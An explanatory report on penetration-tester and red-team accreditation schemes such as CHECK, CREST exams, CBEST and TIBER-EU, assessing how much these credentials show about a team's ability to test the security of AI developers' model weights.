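# Penetration-tester accreditation (CREST, CHECK and similar schemes) as evidence of red-team skill in tests of AI lab security

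## What are penetration tests, red teams and tester accreditations?

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses and report them to the owner. The testers use the tools and methods that a real attacker might use, and the owner can then fix the weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. Banks, companies and government departments routinely buy these tests, mostly from specialist firms. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, runs a scheme called CHECK under which approved firms test government systems. The NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* page compares a test to a visit to the doctor, who looks for high blood pressure while there is still time to treat it.

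Most patients cannot tell a good doctor from a bad one, so they rely on the medical licence. Security testing has similar credentials: exams for testers, audits of firms, government vetting and regulators' lists of approved suppliers. These give a buyer some reason to think that a firm will do a competent job without breaking anything. It is much harder to tell whether an accredited firm could also do what a state's hackers can do, and this has begun to matter to AI developers as well as to banks.

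### One company, three tests

Suppose a payments company buys a penetration test to find out whether its new mobile app is safe to release. The company and the testing firm agree a list of targets, here the app and the servers behind it, and the testers test nothing else. The company's IT staff know about the test and help with it. Customers of a CHECK test, for example, have to hand over network diagrams and security procedures and set up test accounts before work starts, according to the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer’s Guide* (2024). The testers then look for weaknesses and exploit them, whereas in a vulnerability assessment analysts only confirm that a weakness exists, as the US training institute SANS explains in *Shifting from Penetration Testing to Red Team and Purple Team*. A test usually lasts days to weeks, according to the security firm IOActive (2026). At the end the company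 gets a list of weaknesses with advice on fixing them, but it learns almost nothing about whether its staff would have noticed an intruder.

A year later the company wants to know whether a criminal gang could send money out of its payment system without being stopped. It hires a red team, which imitates an attacker against the whole organisation. The team gets a goal and chooses its own route, perhaps a fraudulent email to a clerk, a forgotten server in a foreign office, or a visit to the building in a courier's uniform. Only a handful of executives know about the exercise, so the security staff, called the blue team, have to treat whatever they see as real. The practitioner Daniel Miessler, in *The Difference Between a Penetration Test and a Red Team Engagement*, wants these campaigns to last weeks, months or even years, so that defenders are never sure whether odd behaviour comes from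 the red team or a real attacker. The report is closer to a narrative than a list, and covers how the team got in, what the defenders noticed and when, and how far the team had got by then. It will probably miss most of the weaknesses in the app, because a team that gets in by email in the first week has no reason to look at the app.

Suppose the company has grown so large that its failure would hurt the rest of the financial system, and its regulator asks for a threat-led penetration test. This is a red-team test on live systems, with scenarios based on intelligence about likely attackers. A threat-intelligence firm first works out who would plausibly attack the company and what they could learn about it from outside. The testers then turn this into attack plans. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) requires at least 12 weeks of active testing and at least three scenarios,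 which between them cover interrupted services, corrupted data and stolen information. In the UK's equivalent, CBEST, testing takes about 14 weeks and the whole project takes 9 to 12 months on average, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024).

Secrecy is much more formal in these tests. The Bank of England advises the company to give the project a code name unrelated to its own name, and wants the testers to tell it if they suspect that someone has tipped off the security staff. Under TIBER-EU, an official from the supervising authority can refuse to recognise a test whose secrecy has been broken. Reporting is also more extensive, though neither CBEST nor TIBER-EU has a pass mark. After a CBEST test, the board and the technical managers get separate summaries, both showing how far the testers progressed through each scenario. The regulator gets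 the report without the sensitive technical detail and monitors the repairs, which can take a year or longer.

A covert attack on live systems over several months has several names. EU law calls it "threat-led penetration testing", the ECB calls it a red-team test, and the Bank of England calls the attack stage of CBEST "penetration testing". A company that reports a successful "penetration test" may mean this kind of attack or a week spent testing one website.

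### The bodies that issue the approvals

CREST is an international non-profit membership body that certifies individual testers and accredits testing companies. According to CREST's *Our Vision*, it has been active since 2006 and has over 500 accredited companies and thousands of certified professionals. The NCSC decides which firms may work under CHECK, but issues no general-purpose certificate of its own. CHECK's customers are central government, other public bodies and the operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water.

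The UK Cyber Security Council, Britain's professional body for cyber security, awards the graded professional titles (Practitioner, Principal and Chartered) that CHECK testers must hold. The Cyber Scheme is an exam body that competes with CREST in the UK. The NCSC accepts either body's exams as proof that a tester meets the technical standard for CHECK (The Cyber Scheme, *Becoming a CHECK Provider*).

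Two US organisations, OffSec and SANS, train and examine testers in many countries. OffSec is best known for the OSCP (Offensive Security Certified Professional) certificate. SANS teaches courses, and its sister body GIAC sets the exams for many of them. Testing firms often show these certificates on their websites beside the CREST and CHECK logos.

### What each approval is evidence of

The logos on a testing firm's website represent separate facts about different things, and a firm can have any of them without the rest. A buyer who sees them in a row may read them as one fact.

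Certification belongs to a person, who keeps it when changing employer. It shows that on the day of the exam the person had the knowledge, and in a practical exam the skill, that the examiners were testing. It is the only one of these approvals based on an individual's observed performance, so it matters most to anyone who wants to know how good a team is. How much it shows depends on what the exam covered and how long ago the person took it.

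Accreditation is given to a company, and it is mainly evidence about process. To join CREST, a company submits the policies, processes and procedures behind its services, which CREST's staff assess before approving membership. The annual renewal is a lighter check. The company also signs a code of conduct, so customers have somewhere to complain. All this makes the company more likely to agree the scope properly, look after the customer's data and write a usable report, but it is weak evidence about the particular people who do the work. The Bank of England seems to recognise this problem, since it tells firms under test to alert the regulators if they suspect that a provider is using underqualified staff.

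A security clearance means that a government has vetted a person's background and decided to trust them with sensitive material. Every CHECK tester needs at least SC (Security Check) clearance, which is sensible for people who will see the inside of government networks, but it doesn't show that they are skilled testers. The NCSC's assurance of trustworthiness is also limited. It does not sponsor all the clearances, leaves customers to confirm that they are valid, and warns them not to treat a firm's CHECK membership as a guarantee that using the firm is free of security risk.

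Permission is the last of these, and it comes in two forms. A regulator may restrict a kind of test to approved suppliers. The Bank of England does this for CBEST. It requires CREST membership as well as its own approval, which, confusingly, it also calls "accreditation". The testers also need the consent of whoever owns the systems. Without it they risk breaking the UK's Computer Misuse Act, the law against hacking, whatever certificates they hold. A place on a regulator's list shows that a firm has met that regulator's conditions for one sector, but not how it would perform against a different kind of target, such as a cluster of computers used to train an AI model.

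A small group of highly skilled attackers might therefore lack accreditation because it has no written complaints procedure, and lack security clearance because no government department has sponsored it. A large consultancy might have every approval but send two recently qualified staff. Even if such cases are rare, they matter to anyone who has only the accreditation logos to judge by.

### Why the schemes exist

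The most obvious reason for accreditation is that buyers cannot judge testers. Miessler complains that thousands of companies sell penetration tests and that a customer has "no way of knowing" whether they will get automated scanner output or careful manual work. He also thinks that only a tiny percentage of security firms can carry out a red-team test. He gives no count, and a practitioner has some interest in saying so, but the complaint about buyers is hard to dispute. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning one whose quality the customer cannot assess even after receiving it. A customer cannot easily tell a bad penetration test from a good test of a well-defended system, because both produce a short, reassuring report.

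CREST grew out of this problem. Customers wanted somebody to vouch for suppliers, and the better suppliers wanted to stand apart from the cheap ones. Counter Terror Business' *CREST*, a profile on an awards website, traces the organisation's founding to a need for "more regulated professional services". That is the industry's own account, but it fits when CREST was founded and the form it took.

The other reason is that testers who work on live systems can crash them, cut off customers, or lose, alter or expose data. The ECB lists all of these among the risks of a TIBER-EU test and says it deliberately set stringent requirements for testers because of them. The Bank of England says that using accredited providers is partly a way to reduce the risk of harm to important live systems.

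A regulator that worries about outages will favour testers who are careful and document their work. These qualities overlap only partly with the ability to get into a well-defended network unnoticed. A scheme can therefore serve the regulator well and still provide little evidence of how a team compares with a hostile state's attackers.

### What it means when testers find nothing

AI developers need to protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Some developers say that their security would hold against certain kinds of attacker. The research organisation RAND has ranked attackers who might target model weights, from amateurs up to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Outsiders cannot inspect a developer's defences. At best they learn that a team tried to reach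 the weights and failed, and they have to judge how much that shows about the developer's security.

A successful break-in proves that a way in exists, no matter who found it. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that regulators who reviewed a set of CBEST tests in 2025 found that firms often lacked strong configuration practices. That finding is credible whether or not the testers were as skilled as a foreign intelligence service. When testers fail to break in, what the result shows about security depends mostly on how skilled they were.

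An example with invented numbers shows how much the testing team's skill matters. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a path to the weights exists which a state could use. A strong team would find such a path 90% of the time, and a weak team 30% of the time. If the team reports finding nothing, the chance that a path exists falls to about 9% if the team is strong, but only to about 41% if it is weak. An outsider who thinks either team is equally likely to have done the test would put the chance at about 29%. A certificate helps this outsider only to the extent that strong teams are more likely to hold it than weak ones. If both are equally likely to hold it, the estimate stays at 29%, even if every holder is competent by the standards of the trade.

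Testers may also fail to get in for reasons other than a lack of skill. They may have had too little time, or the agreed scope may have excluded the route a real attacker would take. The ECB acknowledges that a red team can stall because time runs short or because the defences hold. Its remedy is a "leg-up", in which the company gives the testers some access or information they failed to get themselves, so that they can go on to examine what lies behind the obstacle. Leg-ups make good use of a limited test, but a reader needs a record of them to interpret the result. For example, testers who reached the model weights may have broken in, or the developer may have given them a staff account on the internal network.

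Law and ethics also limit testers, however skilled they are. Real attackers may prepare for months and can bribe, threaten or steal to learn how an internal network works. The ECB and the Bank of England both name this as the hardest knowledge to get by legitimate means. Attackers may also know of software flaws that nobody has published. The UK government's definition of the skill, *Penetration testing*, refers to identifying and testing for "public domain vulnerabilities", meaning publicly known flaws. A tester can be good at this without ever dealing with an unpublished flaw.

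The Bank of England asks testers, at the review after a CBEST test, for their opinion on what else they could have achieved with more time and resources, since real attackers do not work to a 14-week schedule. From a strong team, that opinion may be the most useful part of the exercise. A weak team is poorly placed to give it, because it would have to describe attacks it does not know how to carry out.

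## What does the NCSC's CHECK scheme require of a tester?

Testers can join CHECK only through a company. The NCSC approves companies and then registers the testers each one puts forward, so the scheme has separate rules for companies and testers. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) contains both sets of rules and explains how to run a test and write the report. Version 1.1, from November 2024, appears to be the latest edition, although the NCSC promised in it to review the text every autumn and publish the result the following February.

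### What the company has to show

According to The Cyber Scheme, the NCSC opens CHECK to new companies only from time to time, and they have four weeks to apply. Each applicant submits two recent reports written by someone it proposes as a team leader. The NCSC therefore sees real work before it admits a firm, and that work is better evidence than a written policy.

The company also needs Cyber Essentials Plus, a government-backed certificate that its own systems have basic protections against common attacks. Those protections matter because a testing firm's files describe how to break into its customers' networks. The certificate doesn't measure how skilled the firm's testers are at attacking.

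The NCSC wants named people in three roles: a Service Owner responsible for the business side, a Technical Lead responsible for the quality of the testing service, and a Team Leader responsible for each individual test. It would "normally expect" the Technical Lead to be an experienced penetration tester, but does not require it. People who do CHECK work for one company may not do it for any other, so several firms cannot share one well-qualified person.

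The background checks are modest. The NCSC looks for convictions, such as fraud or tax evasion, that could bar a firm from government contracts. It also checks the firm's credit rating, though a poor rating does not automatically exclude the firm. Every member's customer contracts must allow the member to give the NCSC a copy of the report, which makes the scheme's continuing quality checks possible.

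### What each tester has to hold

A test team may contain only registered CHECK Team Leaders and CHECK Team Members. The team leader in charge must be qualified in the type of system being tested, either infrastructure (networks and servers) or web applications. The table combines the NCSC's rules with The Cyber Scheme's (2025) list of accepted exams.

| | Team Member | Team Leader |
|---|---|---|
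| Professional title | Practitioner | Principal or Chartered |
| Exam certificate | CREST's CRT or The Cyber Scheme's CSTM | CREST's CCT or The Cyber Scheme's CSTL |
| Security clearance | SC or higher | SC or higher |
| Employment | Employee or subcontractor | Permanent employee |
| Track record | No requirement | Satisfactory work for customers |

Team Member is a fairly junior grade. The UK government's career framework for its own security staff lists it, alongside the OSCP, among the qualifications for people who test complex infrastructure only under supervision. CHECK provides that supervision through the team leader, who must be reachable throughout the test and sign off the report. However, the Standard sets no minimum amount of hands-on testing for the leader. A customer who wants the most experienced person to do the difficult parts should ask for that in the contract.

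### From exams to professional titles

An approved exam used to be enough to show that a CHECK tester was competent, but the NCSC changed this in November 2024 and now requires a title from the UK Cyber Security Council. The change follows the UK government's wider policy of building cyber security careers around the Council's titles. Team leaders had until 31 March 2025 to get theirs. According to The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications*, team members already on the NCSC's register on 4 December 2024 had until 31 March 2026, while newcomers needed a title before they could start. Anyone who missed their deadline could not do CHECK work until they had a title.

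The UK Cyber Security Council licenses CREST and The Cyber Scheme to assess applicants for professional titles. Part A of the assessment is technical and can be met with a valid exam certificate. Parts B to E cover what The Cyber Scheme calls soft skills. For these, applicants fill in a form with examples from their own work, then either have an interview with an experienced tester or supply a written statement from someone independent. CREST asks for a recommendation from the employer and doesn't interview most applicants, according to Meaker (2024), in *UK Cyber Security Council licences CREST to award professional titles*. An interview with a skilled tester seems the better check, since an employer who needs titled staff to stay in CHECK has a reason to recommend them.

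The UK Cyber Security Council's *Standard of Professional Competence and Commitment* (2023) gives guidance on what applicants should be able to show. A Principal should be able to scope a test of a large or complex environment, know the relevant law, keep accurate records, judge which findings the client needs to hear about immediately, and present results comfortably to senior managers. A Chartered tester should do the same in more depth and be comfortable presenting to a board. Applicants need detailed knowledge of at least 80% of the competences and an acceptable level in the rest. The guidance doesn't cover finding unknown flaws, staying hidden from defenders or imitating a particular class of attacker.

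The exam therefore still provides nearly all the evidence of technical skill. CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing* confirms that the NCSC treats the old exams as covering most of the technical requirements for a title, leaving mainly the non-technical ones to assess. The reform gives customers better evidence that a tester will behave professionally, but little new evidence that the tester is a better attacker.

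In June 2025, the UK Cyber Security Council's *UK CSC update on UK CSC Professional Registration and Re-Validation Requirements* (2025) told title holders that they must have a valid exam certificate at all times and renew it every three years. Lewis Cradduck (2025), in *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*, wrote on the blog of the testing firm Pen Test Partners that a certificate valid at the time of application covers a tester for three years, even if it expires in the meantime. The Council's letter contradicts this, and CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)* supports the Council's position. Testers must also complete 75 hours of professional development over three years, or about three working days a year.

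### What the exams test

The Cyber Scheme's infrastructure exam for team leaders costs £1,600 plus VAT and resembles a small penetration test. The candidate hears a briefing and has up to ten minutes to ask about the scope, with an assessor playing the client. The candidate then connects a laptop to the exam network and has four and a half hours to explore it and break into its machines. In an interview afterwards, the candidate draws the network on a whiteboard, including its machines, subnets, firewalls and routes, and explains the main findings to the client.

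The Cyber Scheme's *Cyber Scheme Team Leader (CSTL) Infrastructure Exam* lists six things a candidate must demonstrate to pass. Two concern dealing with the client and knowing the process and the law. The other four are core ability to map a network, core ability to exploit Windows systems, core ability to exploit Unix systems, and advanced ability against any one of Windows, Unix or network devices. Candidates also need to know how to get past firewalls, but the pass criteria do not include avoiding detection by a security team.

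The syllabus, *The CSTL-INF (Cyber Scheme Team Leader – Infrastructure)* (2026), mostly covers known weaknesses. Candidates should be able to exploit "common misconfigurations or vulnerabilities" and use them to move through a network. For common Windows applications, the syllabus refers to flaws with publicly available exploit code. Candidates need only understand how people develop exploits for new vulnerabilities, whereas they often have to demonstrate other skills.

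This is still a serious exam. A person who passes has broken into unfamiliar machines under time pressure, with an assessor present, and then explained the work face to face, which many people with security qualifications have never had to do. But a good candidate has to be able to get into the exam network in an afternoon, so it has to contain weaknesses that a competent tester will recognise. The exam shows whether someone can do ordinary penetration testing, but it was never meant to distinguish good testers from exceptional ones.

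The Team Member exam consists of a practical, an interview and a written executive summary, with no AI or report-writing tools, according to The Cyber Scheme's *CSTM (Cyber Scheme Team Member)*. The organisation recently changed the interview because it worried that candidates relied too heavily on AI. The Cyber Scheme's *The CSTM (Cyber Scheme Team Member)* (2026) says candidates must answer without notes from 1 March 2026, and that every question is published in advance. Someone can now pass the interview by preparing diligently, so the practical matters more as evidence of skill.

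### Did the change cause a shortage of testers?

There is little public evidence of how many CHECK testers have qualified. The UK Cyber Security Council's *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2025) records 386 new registrants that year, up from 231 the year before, and reports that NCSC sponsorship paid for 196 people to register. The 386 covers all the Council's specialisms, including auditors and incident responders, so it does not show how many CHECK testers qualified.

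Job adverts are no clearer. IT Jobs Watch's *CHECK Team Member Jobs* (2025) counted 8 permanent UK vacancies that mentioned the Team Member qualification in the six months to May 2025, against 32 in the same period of 2024 and 56 in 2023. Median advertised pay rose 19% to £62,500, which might suggest scarcity, but only five adverts gave a salary. Employers short of testers would normally advertise more, but they may have started asking for the new titles or trained existing staff.

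The change caused some confusion. CREST's page on the new requirements told team members in one place that they needed a Practitioner title and in another that they needed a Principal one. The change also makes CHECK depend on the Council, a small organisation with uncertain finances. The Council had about 13 staff in the year to March 2025, its government grant is shrinking, and its trustees reported a "material uncertainty" over whether its commercial income would grow as forecast.

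### How a CHECK test works

The company and the customer first agree the scope, which covers the system and its components, the threats the system has to withstand, and the kinds of test to run. The team leader says what testing a full assessment would need. If the customer asks for a test that will not help, the company has to say so, and if the customer insists, the company has to record the disagreement in the report.

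The customer can also exclude fragile or critical components from testing. The testers then have to assess them in some other way, such as by checking their version and patch numbers against lists of known flaws. That is a sensible compromise for a system that must not go down, but such a check cannot reveal unpublished flaws.

The company must also describe its tools, so that the customer knows they are safe and come from trusted sources, and discuss any extra tools before using them. These rules don't ban tools that the testers have written themselves, but a tester who wants to try a new tool partway through has to stop and explain it first, which a real attacker doesn't have to do.

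The NCSC then requires the company to test for "all obvious potential vulnerabilities" within the scope. It doesn't define "obvious", but two annexes set the minimum activities. For infrastructure, the testers must:

- map the network and look for open ports, the points at which a machine accepts connections
- identify the services running behind those ports
- assess the services for vulnerabilities and exploit the ones they find
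- carry out "post-exploitation", meaning what an attacker does after getting in, such as gaining more privileges or moving to other machines

The minimum for web applications is similar, but testers must also work through the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of the most serious web application risks, and repeat their tests from accounts with different levels of access. The NCSC credits the definitions in these annexes to a small language model made by the AI company Perplexity.

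Testers may use automated scanners, but a report that relies heavily on their output without interpreting it fails the Standard. Testers must not deliberately damage the system. When they finish, they must remove as far as possible whatever they left behind, and erase the test data or store it securely.

### What a compliant test can leave untried

Suppose a government agency orders a CHECK test of its system for processing licence applications. The scope covers a web application, the servers behind it and the 2,000 staff laptops that connect to it. An old database is out of scope because nobody is sure it would restart after a crash. The team has ten days. It maps the network, scans the servers, finds a well-known flaw in one, uses it to gain administrator rights, and shows that an attacker could then read every licence application. The report rates the problem as high risk and explains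 how to fix it. The test is useful and meets the Standard.

The team has not looked for an unpublished flaw in the agency's remote-access gateway, since that could take months of specialist work. It has not attacked the contractor who maintains the web application and could hide malicious code in an update. The agency didn't ask for a fraudulent email to an administrator, so the team has not sent one. Like most penetration tests, this one reveals little about detection. The Standard lists attempts to defeat detection systems as a typical part of a test strategy, but it also requires the company and the customer to stay in contact so that both know which tests are under way.

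The team may also have examined only some of the laptops. Under the Standard, sampling should suit the system, and Cradduck gives a minimum of 10% for a large estate. An attacker needs to find only one laptop with an administrator's password saved on it. If three of the 2,000 laptops have one, a team that picks 200 at random has about a 73% chance of missing all three.

The Standard allows the agency to commission a better test by naming a hostile state as one of the threats, paying for more time and widening the scope. The company would then have to test against that threat. A highly skilled team would probably do this much better than an ordinary one, but both could meet the Standard, and their reports would carry the same CHECK logo.

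### What CHECK tells a buyer

CHECK suits government departments well because they need many tests every year, done safely by people they can trust with the results. Its reports all use the same four risk ratings and must propose a solution for every weakness, so a department can change supplier without learning a new format. A minimum standard built around obvious weaknesses is also useful, since UK regulators found basic configuration problems even in the tests of major banks they reviewed in 2025.

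Test reports are the best evidence of quality that CHECK produces. Members send the NCSC their reports on all systems classified below SECRET, and the NCSC samples them at random throughout the year. Unlike an exam pass, these reports show what teams do for paying customers. According to Cradduck, the NCSC has increased the number and frequency of its reviews after finding that too many reports were "tool output dumps". He says team leaders can lose their CHECK status over poor reports. If he is right, the reviews catch poor work, but they also show that approved companies with certified testers had been submitting it.

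A reviewer reading a test report can see that the testers checked their findings and covered the required steps, but usually cannot see which weaknesses they missed. The NCSC is best placed to get around this, because it receives reports from every CHECK company and could notice if one regularly found less than others did on similar systems. Its guide for buyers describes quality checks and research into national trends, but no comparison of this kind.

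The NCSC keeps the results of its reviews confidential between itself and the company and publishes no grades, so a buyer choosing between two CHECK companies learns only that both are members. Some customers are already uneasy about handing their reports to the NCSC, and public rankings could make them more so. Rankings might also lead companies to write reports to please the reviewers.

The NCSC's oversight is also weakest for the systems that would most interest a hostile state. Customers keep the reports on systems classified SECRET and above, and the NCSC sees them only if it asks. The NCSC says it has not assessed any CHECK company's ability to research and analyse unusual technology, such as industrial control systems, and advises buyers to take extra steps to verify suppliers' claims.

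## What do CREST's exams and company accreditation examine?

The NCSC relies on CREST and The Cyber Scheme to examine the people who do CHECK work. CREST's two CHECK exams are part of a longer series that starts with a multiple-choice paper for beginners and ends with two certificates for people who run red-team tests. CREST also accredits companies, based on quite different evidence.

### The ladder of exams

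CREST's lowest-level exam, the CREST Practitioner Security Analyst (CPSA), is multiple-choice and covers networks, operating systems and websites. CREST calls it entry-level, but also claims that passing shows someone is qualified for a hands-on testing job at the level of about two years' experience. One sample question asks how many IP addresses a "Class B" network contains (65,536). The pass mark is 60%, and candidates who fail can retake the exam after a week.

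A valid CPSA certificate lets a tester book the CREST Registered Penetration Tester (CRT) exam, which the NCSC accepts for CHECK Team Members. The next exam, for Team Leaders, is the CREST Certified Tester (CCT), which has separate versions for infrastructure and web applications. The other two exams are for red-team tests. Certified Red Team Specialist (CCRTS) is for the person who leads the attack, and Certified Red Team Manager (CCRTM) is for the person who runs the project.

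| Exam | Format | Length | Notes and files allowed | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPSA | 120 multiple-choice questions | 2 hours | None | 3 years |
| CRT | Practical | 2.5 hours | Files uploaded beforehand | 3 years |
| CCT Infrastructure or Application | Written paper and practical | 3 hours each | Written: none. Practical: files uploaded beforehand | 3 years |
| CCRTS | Written paper and practical | 3 hours each | Written: none. Practical: files uploaded beforehand | 3 years |
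| CCRTM | Two written papers, no practical | 3 hours each | None | 3 years |

CREST (2024) confirmed the three-year limit when it overhauled its exams. A certificate can therefore reflect an exam performance from nearly three years earlier, while defensive software changes every few months.

Some testers get the CRT without sitting its practical exam, because CREST recognises OffSec's OSCP as equivalent. In *I passed the CREST CPSA*, robscharf describes receiving the CRT certificate for passing the CPSA while already holding an OSCP. CRT holders may therefore have shown their practical skill in either CREST's exam or OffSec's.

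### What ordinary testers have to do

In the CRT exam, candidates use a computer supplied by CREST to attack a small network built for the exam. According to CREST, they have to find machines, exploit weaknesses that a vulnerability scanner would typically spot, break out of a locked-down desktop, reach systems that the network's routing makes inaccessible, and attack several simple websites. Most successes produce a "trophy", a short piece of text that the candidate copies into the answer sheet by hand. In one sample question, the candidate gets a machine's address and has to exploit the machine and find the trophy in a file with "trophy" or "secret" in its name. The exam has 100 marks for infrastructure and 60 for web applications, and candidates need 60% in each to pass.

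Trophies make marking cheap and objective because a computer can check them without an examiner's judgement. But they show only that the candidate reached them, so someone who tried every tool in turn gets the same marks as someone who saw the weakness at once. The candidate also knows from the question that a way in exists and which machine has it. A tester on a customer's network knows neither, and much of the skill is in deciding where to look.

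CREST has limited freedom over what the CRT covers, because the exam has to suit CHECK. One candidate asked why the syllabus still included "finger", an early internet protocol for finding out who uses a machine, which the candidate said nobody had used since before 2000. CREST replied that it has to cover every topic in the NCSC's CHECK standard. It has shifted the balance towards current work by raising the web application marks from 20 to 60.

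The CCT is much harder. CREST aims the infrastructure version at people with at least five or six years' experience. The practical has five modules worth 180 marks in total, and candidates get about a minute per mark. In a typical Windows module, the candidate gains access to one machine, works out which users and privileges exist, moves to other machines and acquires more powerful accounts. This is a reasonable small-scale version of how an attacker moves through a company's network. The written paper adds a scenario that tests whether the candidate can assess risk and write a report.

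CREST's *Top Tips* (2024) explains, however, that the exam's modules reflect weaknesses a tester might meet in real work, with their number and complexity scaled down to fit the time. Guessing or cracking a password should take a few minutes at most, and a candidate still waiting after that has probably chosen the wrong method. CREST also warns candidates to avoid "rabbit holes" and to move on when stuck, since there is no time to learn a technique during the exam. This is sound advice for passing, but someone attacking a very well-defended system may have to spend weeks on a single problem.

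CREST's *CCT INF FAQs* describes the CCT infrastructure exam as a test of the ability to find "known vulnerabilities" across common networks, applications and databases, and CREST describes the CCT application exam in almost the same words. The Cyber Scheme's team leader syllabus has the same emphasis, so a CHECK customer gets much the same assurance from either body.

### The Red Team Specialist exam

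The CCRTS comes closest to testing the skills of an attacker who wants to stay hidden, and the Bank of England requires it for CBEST. CREST aims it at people with hands-on experience of leading red-team tests, but it has no prerequisites. It costs £1,600 plus VAT, according to CREST's *CCRTS FAQs*.

The written paper has an hour of multiple-choice questions worth 60 marks and a two-hour scenario worth 120. Candidates need two thirds of the marks in each part. For the scenario, they get threat intelligence about a fictional target and answer questions on agreeing the scope, managing risk, choosing techniques and reporting to the client.

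The practical also lasts three hours, with another 15 minutes for reading. A second intelligence pack describes the target, the attacker to imitate and the goal, and includes details such as domain names and users. The candidate works from two supplied machines, one running Windows and one running Linux. CREST equips both with a licensed copy of Cobalt Strike, commercial software that red teams use to control machines they have broken into, and several alternatives to it.

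Candidates can also upload up to 100 MB of their own files beforehand. CREST says that everything needed to pass is already on the machines, but in the same passage tells candidates to bring any files they need to get past antivirus software. Red teams normally prepare such files in advance, but this means the exam can't show whether the candidate made them or got them from a colleague.

The practical has two scores:

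- The "assault course" carries 180 marks, and the candidate needs 120. These marks are for breaking in and moving through the network.
- The part on tactics, tradecraft and operational security carries 120 marks, and the candidate needs 60. The exam system calculates these marks from whether its defences detected the candidate.

A candidate has to pass both parts, so someone who reaches every target but sets off too many alarms will fail. The CRT, as CREST describes it, does not fail candidates for setting off alarms. Scoring both parts is an improvement on scoring trophies alone, because it gives credit for how the candidate reached the targets.

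The detection score has limits as evidence, though. A candidate can lose half the marks and still pass, and CREST doesn't explain in its guidance how many marks each detection loses. Software does the detecting and the scoring, so candidates don't have to deceive an analyst who notices something odd and starts to investigate. The time limit matters even more, because intruders often stay hidden by doing very little for long periods, and a candidate with 300 marks to earn in 180 minutes can't do that. CBEST and TIBER-EU tests give the same person about three months.

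The practical is marked automatically, and results usually arrive within a day. Results for the written scenario take up to 20 days, which suggests that people read those answers. The invigilator at the test centre deals only with procedure and faults, so no technical expert needs to watch the candidate work.

Another commercial exam, the Certified Red Team Operator (CRTO), measures much the same skills over a longer period. robinx0's *My CRTO Exam Review* describes a single 24-hour sitting against a network of several Windows domains, with Cobalt Strike as the main tool. Another candidate, thottysploity, reports that writing to a particular server, the main objective, earns 50 of the 100 points, which is not enough to pass, and that the rest depend on staying undetected. Both accounts are blog posts by people who had just passed, so they may flatter the exam. Even so, candidates can be much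 more patient in a day than in three hours, and CREST could lengthen its practical without changing anything else.

### What candidates do and what they only write about

CREST's syllabus for the specialist exam lists 50 skills and how candidates must demonstrate each one. The table below uses the May 2024 edition (CREST, 2024), published when the exam was still called Certified Simulated Attack Specialist (CCSAS). CREST's current outline has the same eight headings. An "implant" is a program that a red team leaves on a machine to control it from outside.

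| Area | Tested hands-on | Tested only in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and conduct | Record keeping, use of threat intelligence | Law, scoping, risk, client communication, protecting the operation, social engineering, physical security, threat modelling |
| Core technical skills | Networks, mapping, cryptography, file permissions, auditing, scripting | None |
| Reconnaissance | Internet domain name records | Registration records, searches of websites and social media, cloud and other third parties |
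| Implants | Choosing and using public implants, booby-trapped documents, surviving a restart | Designing an implant, physical devices such as keystroke recorders |
| Getting in | Email, other applications, supply chain, internet-facing systems, insiders, stolen logins | None |
| Moving through the network | Windows domains, finding users and files, browsers, business applications | Cloud directory services |
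| Evasion | Antivirus and monitoring software, network monitoring, perimeter filters, stealth | None |
| Controlling machines from outside | Outbound connections, tunnelling, encryption | Hiding where an attack comes from |

Hands-on testing covers 34 of the 50 skills. Three hours allows about five minutes per skill, so a sitting must either test a sample of them or test most of them briefly. A candidate who passed has shown some of these skills under exam conditions and has studied the rest.

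The syllabus expects candidates to use publicly available implants in the practical, but tests implant design only in writing. Candidates also need to modify open-source tools so that antivirus software doesn't recognise them, and to defeat security controls that run in user mode. They need to know about operating system flaws, "particularly those for which robust exploit code exists in the public domain". The syllabus doesn't include finding unpublished flaws or defeating controls that run in the kernel, although advanced attackers do both.

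The exams test social engineering, which means tricking people, mainly in writing. Candidates send malicious emails and build fake login pages in the practical, but they write about cover stories, forged badges and phone calls. This is sensible, since an exam lab has no staff to deceive. The 2024 syllabus tested cloud directory services, the systems that control who can log in to a company's cloud accounts, only by multiple choice, and that is harder to defend.

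One item on stealth requires candidates to know how to avoid detection, but also how to leave traces on purpose when the attacker they are imitating would have left some. This is a difference between a red team's job and a real attacker's. A bank that wants to know whether its staff would notice a particular criminal gang learns little from a team much quieter than the gang.

### What changed from the older exam

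CREST used to require candidates for the specialist exam to hold a valid CCT Infrastructure certificate. It regarded the attack specialist's work as a specialism on top of ordinary penetration testing, and required both certificates for work under STAR, its scheme for simulated attacks. When CREST dropped the prerequisite, a candidate asked whether the exam would have to be longer to cover the material the prerequisite had covered. CREST answered that the new syllabus concentrates on the knowledge essential to the attack specialist's role. The practical exam became half an hour shorter.

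Candidates also had to prepare more for the old practical. CREST's *Certified Simulated Attack Specialist & Manager Examinations Notes for Candidates* told them to bring their own laptop and a working custom implant. The implant had to communicate through a company's web proxy, transfer files, log everything it did and get past typical antivirus products. Candidates attacked a network where simulated users opened attachments and followed links. Today's candidates can use Cobalt Strike and don't need their own implant, although they may upload extra modules.

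The loss is smaller than it looks, because a candidate could presumably have brought an implant that a colleague had written. Still, candidates for the old exam had to bring one and understand it well enough to fix it when something went wrong. However, the old practical based its marks on information that candidates retrieved from the target. They had to cope with antivirus and intrusion detection, but the published marking scheme had no separate score for going unnoticed. An expert red-teamer might well prefer the old exam's entry conditions and the new exam's marking.

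### The Red Team Manager exam

Candidates for CREST's red team manager certification (CCRTM) sit two closed-book papers and don't have to break into any systems. One paper has multiple-choice and long-form questions, and the other is built around a scenario. Candidates need two thirds of the marks in each component. The May 2025 syllabus (CREST, 2025) has nine groups of topics, including project governance, law and ethics, threat intelligence and risk. Candidates also have to discuss the benefits, drawbacks and risks of attack techniques.

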